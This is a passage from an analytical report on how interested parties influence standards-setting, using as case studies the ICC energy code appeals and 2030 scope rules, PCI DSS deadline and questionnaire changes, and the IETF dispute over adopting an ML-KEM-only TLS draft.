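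The builders could not overturn the vote by objecting to who had won it, but appeals on other grounds removed individual measures. Two gas associations joined the two builders' groups in objecting to measures that prepared buildings for electric appliances and cars. One required wiring beside gas appliances so that owners could switch to electric ones later, and others required equipment for charging vehicles. The board removed these as outside the code's scope, according to the International Code Council's *2019 Group B Code Cycle Appeals Concluded*. It also dropped a measure that probably conflicted with federal law on appliances, according to NAHB's *Last Chance*.

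The dispute also led the Council to end the officials' final vote on the energy code. In September 2020 the panel that heard the appeals suggested writing the code through the Council's standards procedure, arguing that a technical subject would benefit from longer debate. A board committee endorsed the proposal in November, and public comments were divided. On 4 March 2021, the International Code Council (2021) announced that the board had adopted the change.

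Under the new procedure, two committees decide the text, one for homes and one for commercial buildings. The International Code Council appointed 48 members to the residential committee and 45 to the commercial one, a third of them government regulators. About 31 officials could therefore vote on the 2024 edition, compared with more than 8,000 for the previous one. The Nevada Governor's Office of Energy was among those that lost the right to vote, according to its *Energy Code Development*. The New Buildings Institute, a non-profit that promotes efficient buildings, objected that cities and states would have less influence over a code they must adopt and enforce, according to Informed Infrastructure's *New ICC framework sidelines local government participation in energy code development* (2021).

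The Council told Congress that its standards procedures include specific provisions against dominance by any one interest. They do, but the change also cut government's share of the final votes from 100% to a third. The Council made the change within 15 months of the first vote in which officials had defied the committees on such a scale. Its stated reason, more time for debate, is plausible, since the old process gave each proposal two hearings and a ballot, while the committees and subcommittees for the 2024 edition met more than 350 times. But the committees could have used that extra time to draft the text and still sent it to the same electorate for the final vote.

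Balance was looser on subcommittees than on the main committees, because the Council only encouraged a reasonable attempt at it. The International Code Council's *IECC Commercial Consensus Subcommittees* (2024) lists 23 members on the commercial subcommittee for walls, roofs and the energy used to make building materials, including 4 regulators and 6 manufacturers. The only member classed as a consumer worked for Disney, a large company that uses buildings but is not the kind of consumer most people would imagine in that seat.

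### The 2024 edition and the nine appeals

The 2024 revision was the first to begin with a commitment that each edition would provide "increased energy savings over the prior edition". The commitment came from the board's statement of intent for the code, quoted in the International Code Council's *Appeals Board Report to ICC Board of Directors* (2024). The statement also allowed optional appendices on greenhouse gases. Committee members were unsure whether measures such as wiring for car chargers could go in the main text. In February 2022, staff told them that the committee could put anything within the code's scope in either the main text or an appendix.

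On the residential committee's first ballot, 16 proposals drew negative votes from a third or more of the members. One member then invited the whole committee to private meetings, where the participants compromised on 12 of the 16. They merged these into a single package, which the committee approved by 38 votes to 9. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research and campaign group with a vote on both committees, says the package weakened some efficiency requirements in exchange for measures to cut emissions.

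Five organisations then filed nine appeals. The appellants were two gas associations, a trade body for makers of heating and cooling equipment, building owners filing jointly with apartment companies, and the Council's own northeastern chapter, represented by local code officials. An appeals board of three voting members, all current or former building officials, heard the appeals over three days. It found that the statement of intent allowed the disputed measures to appear in the main text and that the private meetings had broken no rule, and recommended rejecting all nine appeals.

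In closed session on 18 March 2024, the full board overrode that recommendation for five of the nine. The votes below come from the International Code Council's *ICC Board of Directors Actions Report* (2024).

| Appellant | Measure moved from the main code to an appendix | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Building owners and apartment companies | Stiffer efficiency targets for commercial buildings without heat pumps | 13–5 |
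| Building owners and apartment companies | Controls that let buildings cut electricity use at peak times | 12–6 |
| Building owners and apartment companies | Charging infrastructure for electric vehicles | 10–7 |
| Building owners and apartment companies | Preparation for batteries | 12–5 |
| Northeastern chapter | Preparation of homes for solar panels, electric appliances and vehicle charging | 12–5 |

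The board denied the chapter's other appeal because it requested no specific remedy. It denied the gas and equipment appeals because the votes described above had already given those groups what they wanted. Separately, the board moved all-electric options out of the appendices because courts might find that federal law overrode them.

The board justified all five decisions on grounds of scope. It read the statement of intent as limiting the main text to measures that directly affect energy conservation. It said the committees had violated process by placing other measures there, although staff and the appeals board had both said that the committees could choose where to put them. ACEEE had already accused the Council of breaking its own policies to let the appeals proceed, by doubling the 30-day filing deadline and denying the committees their right to review the appeals first.

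According to the International Code Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), staff had recommended a course that would not disrupt the consensus. The appeals board had advised the directors to clarify the scope before the next edition "while preserving the outcomes of the consensus process". The directors accepted the advice but deleted the quoted phrase. The Council removed the names of the dissenting directors from the published minutes, so city officials who helped elect the board cannot see how each director voted.

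Both sides of the dispute were mixed, so it was not simply a case of industry overruling the public. Leading Builders of America, which had appealed against similar measures in 2020, spoke against the appeals this time, as did two large homebuilders, Beazer Homes and D.R. Horton. Perhaps they did not want to reopen a package that included gains for them. The NEMA (2024) statement, from the electrical manufacturers' association, called the decision an example of how "a select few can overturn the desire of many". The association's members would presumably have sold some of the equipment. On the other side, the American Gas Association's *The ICC’s Board of Directors Made the Right Call* correctly pointed out that the Council's own code officials had appealed too.

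The board's decision did change the terms of the bargain. If ACEEE's description of the package is right, efficiency advocates gave up some insulation or equipment requirements in return for measures that prepare buildings for electric cars and appliances. The board moved those measures to optional appendices but did not restore the requirements the advocates had given up. States can still adopt the appendices, but negotiators in later revisions now know that an appeal can remove one side's gains and leave its concessions in place.

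The edition still saved energy in homes, and the International Code Council expected a gain of roughly 10 percent in commercial buildings.

### The rules for 2030

For the next revision, the 2027 edition, the board approved the scope and intent in September 2024, before appointing the committees that December. According to the International Code Council's *Energy Conservation Consensus Committees*, the residential provisions were complete by 20 July 2026, and the final draft was due to be published on 1 December. According to the New Buildings Institute, the board had excluded new mandatory measures on emissions from this cycle.

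The 2030 edition will change much more. The board approved a draft strategy in December 2025, took public comments in early 2026 and reaffirmed the plan in April. In October, the Council posted a tentative schedule. *2030 IECC/IRC Chap. 11/IECC Expanded (IECCX) Scope & Intent* (International Code Council, 2026) contains the Council's replies to more than 100 comments, which explain four decisions that affect strictness.

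A base code will cover traditional energy conservation. A second code will repeat the base text and add to it, with room for renewable energy, batteries, vehicle charging and limits on greenhouse gases. The Council first called the second code the "expanded" code and renamed it the IECC Stretch on 29 June 2026 (Building Safety Journal, *The International Code Council Finalizes Titles of 2030 International Energy Conservation Code*, 2026). Each code will have its own residential and commercial committees, and the Stretch committees may not edit the base text.

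In earlier cycles, government regulators had to make up at least 33 percent of each committee. That minimum falls to 25 percent for the base code and 20 percent for the Stretch code. As before, no interest category may exceed a third of a committee.

**Payback limits.** The committee will consider a proposal, even for an optional appendix, only if it recovers its cost through lower energy bills within a fixed number of years. The base limits are 7 to 12 years for homes and 10 for commercial buildings (ACEEE, 2026), and the Stretch limit is 30 years. A proposal that meets the limit must still win approval on its technical merits.

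**No promise of progress.** The board dropped the sentence committing each edition to greater savings than the last.

ACEEE and the New Buildings Institute objected to these decisions, but the board left its plan unchanged. The table lists their main objections alongside the Council's replies.

| Decision | Objection | Council's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two codes | New Buildings Institute: the base code is too narrow, and the Stretch code has no stated aim of higher efficiency | States want different things, and a single code has hindered adoption |
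| Fewer government seats | New Buildings Institute: it sidelines the governments that adopt the code | The cap of one third remains, and most standards bodies reserve no seats for government |
| Payback limits | ACEEE: they ignore savings after the limit and the way people finance buildings | Americans own a home for about 12 years on average; the Council will consider other well-supported limits |
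| No promise of progress | ACEEE: the code could stagnate or weaken, so the Council should ban backsliding | The goal is a base code equal to or better than the 2027 edition, but there is no required minimum |

The regional argument has some force. In its 2021 letter, the Council said that roughly a third of states were still using the 2009 energy code or had amended later editions in ways that affected efficiency. A plainer base code might persuade some of them to update. But the old structure already let ambitious states add appendices, so the split mainly changes what every other state gets by default. The payback rule also narrows the choice it is supposed to offer, because it excludes long-payback measures from both the base code's main text and its optional appendices.

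The Council's reply on government seats describes the cap accurately but does not answer the objection. A cap keeps any single category from dominating without guaranteeing seats for the cities and states that will turn the code into law. The New Buildings Institute's *The 2030 IECC* argues that these participants have the most at stake. The lowest minimum, 20 percent, applies to the Stretch code, which exists to serve governments that want to go further.

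The payback rule probably matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose better insulation adds 1,500 dollars to the price of a house and cuts the energy bill by 100 dollars a year. The simple payback period is 15 years, so the base committee could not consider it. But a buyer who adds the 1,500 dollars to a 30-year mortgage at 5 percent pays about 97 dollars a year for it, slightly less than the saving. At 7 percent the payment would be about 120 dollars, more than the saving until energy prices rose. A life-cycle analysis, the method ACEEE prefers, would account for the interest rate, the price of energy and the decades of savings after the first owner sells, whereas simple payback ignores any savings after the limit.

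The Council derived the residential limit from how long people stay in a home, using data from the census, the property company Redfin and the builders' association. The census and Redfin figures are both near 12 years, so there is no sign that the builders distorted the number. The Council's earlier decision to count only one owner's stay is doubtful, because later owners also pay higher energy bills when insulation is thin.

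The New Buildings Institute also fears that opponents will use the payback test to remove requirements from past editions, which could leave the 2030 base code looking like a modernised 2009 edition. An analysis that the U.S. Department of Energy published in June 2026 gives this some support. It found that in most states the cost increase since 2006 takes more than 10 years to pay back, so many of the individual measures presumably exceed the new limits. The Council answers that it expects a committee that removes a measure to replace it with something at least as efficient, but unlike the payback limit, this is not a rule. A deleted measure could also be hard to restore, because the proposal to restore it would have to pass the payback test.

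The federal government was pressing in the same direction. In a letter dated February 2026, the department urged a narrower code. The International Code Council (2026) replied in March that the department's priorities fitted the principles behind the plan, and that the base code would contain no requirements, metrics or credits based on greenhouse gases. The board had published its draft before it received the letter, so the letter cannot have caused the plan, though it may have made the board less willing to change it.

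### Capture by seat, by appeal and by scope

The secrecy of the builders' agreement makes the case that industry captured the code through committee seats look stronger than it is. The best comparison is between the 2021 edition, when officials cast all the final votes, and the 2024 edition, when they had a third of them. Both editions produced large savings, so giving industry far more votes did not bring back the editions that saved 1 percent. ACEEE objects that the old process would almost certainly have saved much more in 2024, which may be true but can't be checked.

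Two other features of the 2024 revision may have limited what industry members could do with their votes. One was the promise that each edition would save more energy than the last. The other was an analysis of the first public draft by the federal laboratory that compares editions, done while the committees could still change the code. If these features kept the edition strict, the 2030 committees will work without the more important one.

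The evidence for capture by appeal is better, because the parties, the measures they wanted removed and the votes that removed them are all on record. In both 2020 and 2024, organisations representing assessed parties lost in the body that wrote or approved the text and then won before the board. This meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test, since the appellants' intent is plain and the outcome moved towards what they wanted. It is harder to show that the outcome moved away from the public interest. A director could sincerely believe that car chargers do not belong in a code about saving energy, and the northeastern code officials, who do not sell buildings, asked for a similar result. The board's conduct is troubling mainly because it reinterpreted the scope after the committees had relied on the staff's reading.

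Control of scope is the most powerful of the three, because whoever sets the scope decides what a committee may discuss. It is also the one with the least evidence on record of who influenced whom. The New Buildings Institute blames a board that has yielded to the same industry groups over several cycles, while the Council blames polarisation among the states. Both accounts fit the 2030 decisions, which a board of government officials made with the support of the federal energy department. It is therefore hard to call the decisions capture, even though they give builders and gas companies much of what they had sought through appeals.

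The committees can recommend a change of scope to the board by a two-thirds vote, but the board makes the final decision. So the allocation of committee seats will matter less for the 2030 edition than it did in 2019. A member who wants to propose a measure with a 15-year payback needs to persuade the 18 directors before a committee vote can help. The remaining outside check is the federal comparison of the 2030 and 2027 base codes, which the Council intends the department to make. It should reveal any loosening of the base code, but only after the 2030 code is published.

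## Handling comments and deadlines: the payment card security standard

The parties to the energy code fought mainly over who could vote and what the text could cover. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has fewer voters, and its text has mostly become stricter. Companies that must meet it have instead won relief through deadlines, reporting forms and the PCI Council's published answers to common questions.

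### Who governs, who comments and who enforces

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Council in 2006. The Council's *Standards Development Policy* (2026) requires an Executive Committee of senior representatives from the card companies to approve every new standard and major revision. Banks, payment processors, software firms and merchants that accept cards can join the Council for an annual fee. Members can comment on drafts and seek a seat on the Board of Advisors, which also votes on major revisions.

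The advisers can influence the draft but cannot veto it. An adviser who votes no has to list the specific changes that would turn the vote into a yes. The Council records a no vote as an abstention if it is unexplained or if the objection is "primarily commercial in nature". If a majority rejects the draft, the Executive Committee can revise it and hold a second ballot, which the draft passes unless 67 percent of the advisers reject it. Even then, the Executive Committee can publish the draft by a unanimous vote, as long as it gives the advisers its reasons. Merchants therefore cannot use the ballot to weaken the text against the card companies' wishes.

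The advisers do not normally vote on guidance or on the forms that merchants use to report compliance. The Council decides case by case whether to invite comments on these.

The card brands enforce the standard together with acquiring banks, which handle card payments for merchants. The brands decide, mostly by yearly transaction volume, which merchants must hire an outside assessor and which may fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025). The assessors are private security firms that the Council approves and the merchants pay.

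The card companies control the standard, but they lose less than might be expected when it is weak. Visa and Mastercard do not issue cards, so when a thief uses a stolen number, the bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer. If the thief used it online, the bank can often pass the loss to the merchant that took the order, which is rarely the one whose website leaked the number. The card companies suffer when customers stop trusting cards, but they also lose fees when a small shop decides that taking cards online is too much trouble. They therefore have a strong reason to prevent large breaches and a weaker one to impose costly controls on small merchants, and the Council's record roughly follows that pattern.

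### The comment rounds

The Council used to ask for comments on the existing edition and then write the next one without showing anyone a draft. According to the trade publication Digital Transactions, version 4.0 was the first edition the Council shared in draft, and every major revision would now have at least two comment rounds.

The first draft, in 2019, drew more than 3,200 comments (PCI SSC, 2020), a record for the Council. Merchants wrote almost 40 percent of the comments from participating organisations, the Council's fee-paying members (PCI SSC, 2020). Their share of all comments was smaller, because assessors commented too. *Securing the Future of Payments* (PCI SSC, 2022) reports that more than 200 organisations sent over 6,000 items of feedback over three years, or about 30 each.

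*A View into Feedback from the PCI DSS v4.0 RFC*, by Holloway (2020), the Council's director of data security standards, lists the subjects that drew the most comment, including password length and annual risk assessments. Each had supporters and opponents, though she did not say how many were on each side. She wrote that the Council weighed the security value of a requirement against whether every kind of business could implement it.

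Outsiders cannot check how well it did so, because only participants may see the comments and the Council's responses. Companies had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part in the round of June and July 2026, although the document under review was the current edition, which the Council had already published. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) also limited each company to 50 entries. The limit is a simple remedy for the flood of material that Wagner described at the Environmental Protection Agency, since a large retailer gets no more entries than a small firm, and it would work just as well without secrecy.

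Closed rounds can also keep out people with useful knowledge. On the day the 2026 round opened, Wijckmans (2026), whose company cside was a paying member, wrote to the web-standards group that works on browser security. He said the Council had partly misunderstood two browser features for controlling scripts and offered to relay the group's views.

### The 2015 extension

SSL and its successor TLS encrypt the traffic between a customer's browser and a shop's website. NIST deprecated SSL in 2014 and has said that no patch could adequately repair SSL or the early versions of TLS. In April 2015 the Council published version 3.1 of the standard, which gave companies until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on these protocols. In December it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018, extending the grace period from 14 months to 38.

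The Council announced the new date in a blog post, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (Gray, 2015), and planned to update the standard itself in 2016. Until the update, anyone who read only the standard had the wrong deadline.

Stephen Orfei, then the Council's general manager, said early feedback had suggested that the change would be technically simple, but merchants, processors and banks later described business problems. American shops were also moving to chip cards at the time. SecurityWeek's *PCI Council Extends Deadline to Migrate Off Vulnerable SSL Encryption* (2015) reports Orfei's account and an objection from Kevin Bocek of the security vendor Venafi, who warned that delay would give criminals more time to exploit the weakness. Gray thanked NIST, a financial security group and four trade associations, including those of restaurants and large retailers, for their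 feedback. There is no public record of which of them asked for more time.

Even with the extension, processors had to offer secure encryption by June 2016, and new systems had to use it from the start. Companies that kept the old protocols had to write a plan for replacing them, which their assessors could check. A shop cannot switch until its processor supports the new protocol, so it made sense to hold processors to the early date and give their customers longer. Two more years was still generous for a flaw that the Council itself called serious.

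### Version 4.0 and its "limited revision"

Version 4.0, published in March 2022, made the standard considerably stricter. It added 64 requirements, 51 of which took effect only on 31 March 2025. Anyone entering the systems that handle card data now needs multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. The minimum password length rose from 7 characters to 12, and companies had to address lower-risk software flaws as well as the worst, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0*.

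The edition also added options for a company to meet a requirement's objective by its own method and to set the frequency of some checks after analysing its own risks. These options help companies with unusual technology, but a company could also use them to do less.

In June 2024 the Council issued version 4.0.1, which PCI SSC's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024) described as a limited revision. It added and deleted no requirements but loosened some existing ones. The rule that companies must install security patches within 30 days went back to covering only critical flaws, as it had before version 4.0.

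A rule on scripts, code that runs in a customer's browser, also became milder. The guidance in version 4.0 had treated a script on a payment page as necessary only if the page needed it to take a payment. Version 4.0.1 accepted any business or technical justification. Jscrambler's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 Released* called this a "significant weakening", but acknowledged that businesses often need scripts that aren't required for taking payments. Jscrambler sells protection against malicious scripts.

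For this revision, the Council invited comments only from its advisers, a panel of assessors and one class of paying members. Even so, version 4.0.1 as a whole remained much stricter than version 3.2.1, which version 4.0 had replaced.

### The shortest form

In online skimming, criminals plant a script on a shop's website that copies the card details customers type. To counter this, Version 4.0 required merchants to authorise and check every script on a payment page (Requirement 6.4.3) and to monitor the page for tampering (Requirement 11.6.1). Both requirements took effect in March 2025.

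Self-Assessment Questionnaire A, the shortest reporting form, is for merchants that outsource all their card processing. Many of them display the processor's payment form in a frame on their own web page, where a malicious script can show customers a fake form instead. The October 2024 version of the questionnaire included both script requirements.

On 30 January 2025, two months before the requirements took effect, the Council announced that it was removing them from the questionnaire. Merchants would instead confirm that their site was "not susceptible to attacks from scripts". These merchants had always assessed themselves, so the change did not remove an outside check. But it replaced named controls, which a merchant can verify it has installed, with a general claim that most small shops have no means of verifying.

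In *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, the Council's communications director, Malone (2025), attributed the change to feedback about the complexity of the two requirements. Both remained in the standard. On PCI SSC's podcast *Coffee with the Council* (2025), Holloway said that smaller merchants found them especially hard to implement, and that skimming attacks had "increased significantly" in recent years. The burden was probably real, since Sansec's *Merchants left guessing at last-minute PCI-DSS u-turn* (2025) put the price of commercial script protection at $15,000 to $100,000 a year.

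Security firms and researchers objected to the process as well as the result. Bowker (2025), in *SAQ A's New Eligibility Criteria*, pointed out that the change had not gone through a comment round, so even the Council's members could not see the feedback behind it. The Council had set up a task force to write guidance on the two requirements, but the security vendor Source Defense, a task force member, wrote in its *Cheat Sheet and Action Plan* (2025) that the Council had made the change solely at its own discretion.

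Helme (2025) complained in *PCI DSS FAQ SAQ WTF BBQ* that one vague sentence had replaced several pages of clear criteria. He had commented on the drafts of version 4.0 and runs a company that sells script monitoring.

At the end of February the Council explained in its *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* (2025) how merchants could make the confirmation. They could use techniques such as those in the two requirements the Council had just removed, or obtain confirmation from their processor that its payment form, if correctly installed, protected the page from script attacks. Merchants that sent customers to the processor's own site did not need to confirm anything. Helme doubted that a processor would vouch for a web page it could not see, and he had found no such confirmation in the documentation of the processors he knew best.

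It is hard to say how much protection the change removed. Source Defense wrote that it affected only a small part of the small-merchant population, while Helme called the questionnaire undoubtedly the most widely used of the Council's forms, but neither gave a count. Like the insulation manufacturers in the energy code, most of the critics sell what the stricter rule would have required, so their claims need checking but may still be right.

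Sansec, however, reported that 99 percent of the skimming incidents it had investigated since 2015 began on compromised servers, where attackers can bypass protections in the browser. If so, removing the requirements did customers little harm. But Sansec sells server scanning, and there appear to be no public figures comparing skimming at these merchants before and after March 2025.

### An official answer that reached larger merchants

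Large merchants normally cannot use the questionnaire because the card brands require them to undergo a full assessment. FAQ 1331, one of the Council's official answers, covers whether an assessor in a full assessment may leave out requirements that a shorter form omits. In May 2025, PCI SSC's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) allowed this if the merchant met all the conditions for the shorter form and agreed with its assessor that the reduced list was enough to secure its systems. It also advised merchants to confirm the approach with their card brands and banks.

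Many merchants and assessors relied on this answer to reduce the number of requirements and the cost of assessment, according to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* (2026). Together with the January change, the answer gave a large retailer with a suitable website an argument for leaving the script requirements out of its full assessment, even though the text of the standard had not changed.

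The Council reversed its 2025 answer on 4 August 2026, explaining in *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (PCI SSC, 2026) that merchants might have misinterpreted it. An assessor may now use a shorter form as a guide only if the card brand or acquiring bank explicitly agrees. In practice, the 2025 answer had left this decision to the merchant and a firm the merchant was paying, both of which could benefit from a shorter assessment. That answer stood for 14 months, long enough to affect at least one yearly assessment for many merchants.

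### Compliance over time

Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, also publishes the longest public record of compliance. For recent years it has counted the companies that met every requirement at an interim check, some months before their yearly assessment. The 2013 figure comes from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), those for 2016 to 2018 from Out-Law (2019), and the last two from Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) and *Methodology State of Compliance*.

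| Year | Companies meeting every requirement |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.3% |

These companies are Verizon's clients, not a random sample. There were only 155 in 2019 and 173 in 2020, when the share from the Asia-Pacific region rose from 9 to 23 percent. The series is therefore too rough for comparing small differences between years, but the fall after 2016 is large. Stricter requirements probably explain little of the fall, because the 2018 edition of the standard made only minor changes. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) describes companies that let controls lapse during the year and restore them for the assessment. The report came out too early to judge the effect of version 4.0.

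The Council had briefly given assessors a way to record such lapses. The version 4.0 forms of March 2022 included the result "In Place with Remediation", for a control that was missing at first but that the company fixed before the assessment ended. In December 2022 the Council dropped this option and promised a separate worksheet for areas needing improvement. Its bulletin, *PCI DSS v4.0 Reporting Updates* (2022), noted that there were "no changes to the Standard". *PCI DSS 4.0* (2022), from the German assessment firm usd, reports that members of the Board of Advisors and the assessors' panel feared the option would suggest that there were different qualities of compliance. That was a reasonable worry for companies that had fixed their faults, but without the option a bank reading the main report could no longer tell them from companies that had kept every control working.

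### Reviewing the dates, forms and guidance

The text of the standard became stricter between versions 3.2.1 and 4.0.1. But suppose a shop displays its processor's payment form in a frame and has no script controls of its own. Judged against the text in April 2025, the shop fails, but it can pass on the questionnaire if its processor has confirmed that the form protects the page. A reviewer re-scoring past assessments would find this difference only by using the forms, dates and official answers that applied at the time, along with the text.

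Change logs are a good place to start looking for signs that a standard was loosened. The log in PCI SSC's *SAQ Instructions Guidelines* (2025) records that the Council deleted the two script requirements from a section explaining why the questionnaire's new requirements matter. A reviewer of an AI standard would need to collect similar documents and track postponements such as those in European AI law.

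It is harder to tell whether merchants captured the 2025 revision of the questionnaire. The Council cited industry complaints and gave the complainants much of what they wanted, but the card companies made the decision, and the harm to customers is unclear. Outsiders cannot establish who asked for what without seeing the feedback, so the case falls short of Carpenter and Moss's test. A standards body could avoid this problem by putting any form, date or official answer that reduces a duty through the same comment round as the standard's text, and by publishing the requests that led to the change.

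## Judging consensus without votes: the Internet Engineering Task Force

The IETF publishes almost everything that the PCI Council keeps private. Anyone can read the comments on a draft, the replies to them and the appeals against the outcome. Because the IETF does not vote, the outcome depends on how a few volunteers interpret a long email thread.

### The rules

The IETF has no formal membership. People take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time, and anyone can join a working group by signing up to its mailing list. Each group's chairs decide when it has reached "rough consensus". Area Directors, who each oversee several groups, make up most of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents for publication.

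The IETF publishes its documents as numbered RFCs ("requests for comments"). RFC 2026 sets out the standards process, including how to appeal decisions. Someone who disagrees with a working group's decision must first raise the disagreement with the chairs, then with the Area Directors, then with the IESG, and finally with the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). At each step, the people hearing the appeal may choose their own procedure.

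In RFC 7282 (2014), Pete Resnick explains that chairs should judge rough consensus by whether the group has dealt with each objection, and pay much less attention to how many people hold it. A single unanswered technical objection can hold up a draft that a hundred people like. A hundred newcomers who arrive to express an opinion need not outweigh five people who have worked through the issues. The group can reject an objection for good reasons and move on, even if the objector never agrees.

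### Commercial interests and delay

Nobody enforces IETF documents, so a company that dislikes a requirement can usually ignore it. The company therefore has less reason to spend years weakening the text than a builder has with an energy code. It has more reason to fight for its own technology, because it may have to redesign its products or pay for a licence if the group picks a rival's design.

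*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012, measured how much such fights delay standards. Simcoe used data on IETF committees and proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the Internet became a business. He calculated the share of each committee's participants who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared standards with the other documents that the same committees published, such as descriptions of new ideas. Both kinds go through the same publication steps, but people have little reason to fight over a document that endorses nothing. A delay that affects only the standards therefore probably comes from conflicting interests, since slow editors would hold up both.

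Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to develop a standard. Private-sector participation grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard. Standards by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

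These findings concern delay and do not show that the standards got worse. Simcoe's mathematical model predicts that delay makes them better. In it, each committee member backs one technology, the technologies improve while the members argue, and the member with the best one can offer concessions to the rest. Some delay is worthwhile because the committee ends up with a better technology. When members gain privately from winning and concessions are costly, they hold out too long, and the further improvement does not justify the extra wait.

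In a safety standard, the same conflict would probably do more harm. Companies that need compatible products all lose something while they wait for a standard, but an assessed party facing a stricter edition loses nothing, because the old edition, or no standard at all, applies in the meantime.

### The dispute over ML-KEM

When two computers open a connection using TLS, they must first agree on a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the older methods. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, should resist such a computer, but cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in it. The usual solution is a hybrid, which runs an older method and ML-KEM together, so that the connection stays secret as long as either one remains unbroken. The TLS working group has approved a hybrid and marked it as recommended.

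The dispute concerned a separate draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which lets the two computers use ML-KEM alone. This option gives less protection than the hybrid, and adding a weaker option is one of the six forms of loosening. TLS also still allows the older methods alone. Unlike them, ML-KEM protects against quantum computers, and it is weaker than them only if it has a flaw.

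Turner (2025), in *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, asked the group on 1 April 2025 whether it should adopt the draft as its own work. Turner and another of the group's three chairs later said that the third, Deirdre Connolly, had recused herself because she was the draft's author. On 15 April the chairs declared consensus to adopt.

Paul Wouters, the Area Director responsible for the group, later reviewed the emails. He counted 30 participants, with 23 in favour (including Connolly), 6 against and 1 ambivalent. His report for the IETF (2025) lists them all by name. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, one of the six opponents, says the numbers are slightly wrong.

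Opponents argued that a second layer of protection adds almost no overhead and guards against surprises. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, notes that researchers have broken 48 percent of the 69 methods that entered the first round of NIST's competition in 2017. One of them, SIKE, had already helped protect tens of millions of real connections. An attack can now break its larger keys in 11 seconds, but those connections kept their protection against ordinary computers because SIKE had run on top of an older method. The 48 percent figure overstates the risk to ML-KEM, since the competition it won eliminated most of the weak entries. SIKE is more worrying because it lasted until 2022.

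Wouters admitted that few supporters had explained why they wanted the draft. The main reason seemed to be that many organisations, including governments outside the United States, must follow NIST's choices. Supporters also said that using one method was simpler. Wouters added that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that software using it alone already existed, and that the IETF could attach warnings only to a document it published.

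Viktor Dukhovni, another of the 23 supporters, made this case more sharply a year later. Dukhovni (2026) wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that most of the arguments against the draft were reasons to choose the hybrid, not reasons to withhold a clear specification of the alternative. He doubted that refusing to publish would stop anyone from using ML-KEM alone. The widely used OpenSSL software supports both forms but enables only the hybrid by default, so using the weaker ML-KEM-only form requires changing the settings at both ends of a connection. Developers who choose defaults are a check from outside the IETF, much as browser makers are for the rules on website certificates.

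The draft is also only "informational", meaning it describes a method without making it an IETF standard, and the registry of TLS options marks it "N" under "Recommended". As Connolly's text explains, N means only that the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable, though Wouters took it as a strong consensus not to recommend the option. The registry has a stronger mark, D, for options the IETF discourages, and participants discussed using D during the adoption call. Another opponent, the cryptographer Tanja Lange, argued that readers would treat any RFC as an endorsement, whichever letter the registry showed, and many purchasing departments probably would.

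### The charge of agency pressure

Bernstein wrote that the US National Security Agency "is trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography," and he accused the IETF's leaders of forcing the document through. These accusations were much more serious than one of bad judgement.

Bernstein's evidence is partly historical. He says that the agency manipulated NIST, ISO and the American standards body ANSI into adopting Dual EC, a random-number generator with a hidden back door. He also quotes an agency budget document that listed a goal to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The rest of his evidence concerns money, because the agency sets the encryption rules for American military purchases. Its current rules call for post-quantum methods on their own, but he points out that one of its own programmes requires two independent layers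 of encryption.

This is evidence of a motive and a record, which is more than most accusations of capture have, but it does not show that the agency produced this result. Suppliers to the American government need a specification to cite, whatever the agency secretly wants. Other bodies wanted one too. The IEEE 802.11 working group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, supported publication in its *Liaison communication to IETF regarding draft-ietf-tls-mlkem* (2026) because it was adding post-quantum methods. Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that the outcome moved away from the public interest. That depends largely on whether ML-KEM has a flaw that nobody has found, which a review of the IETF's procedure cannot settle.

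The case also shows how a voluntary protocol can come under the same pressure as a safety standard. Once a large buyer requires an option, its suppliers become something like assessed parties and want a document that makes their products acceptable.

### Appeals without an answer

Bernstein complained to the chairs in April 2025 and to the Area Directors on 5 June. Wouters refused to process the complaint, partly because its text denied the IETF rights that every contributor must grant. Bernstein appealed to the steering group (IESG) in August. In October, the IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) upheld the refusal and declined to consider whether the working group had reached consensus. Wouters then rejected a revised complaint because it did not follow the format in the steering group's statement of 1 October.

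On 1 November the IESG (2025) acknowledged that one question, whether the chairs had properly called rough consensus, was still unresolved. It told Wouters to answer it, and later that day he replied that the chairs had. This first ruling on the substance of Bernstein's complaint came more than six months after he had raised it, from an official who had already said there was "clearly consensus".

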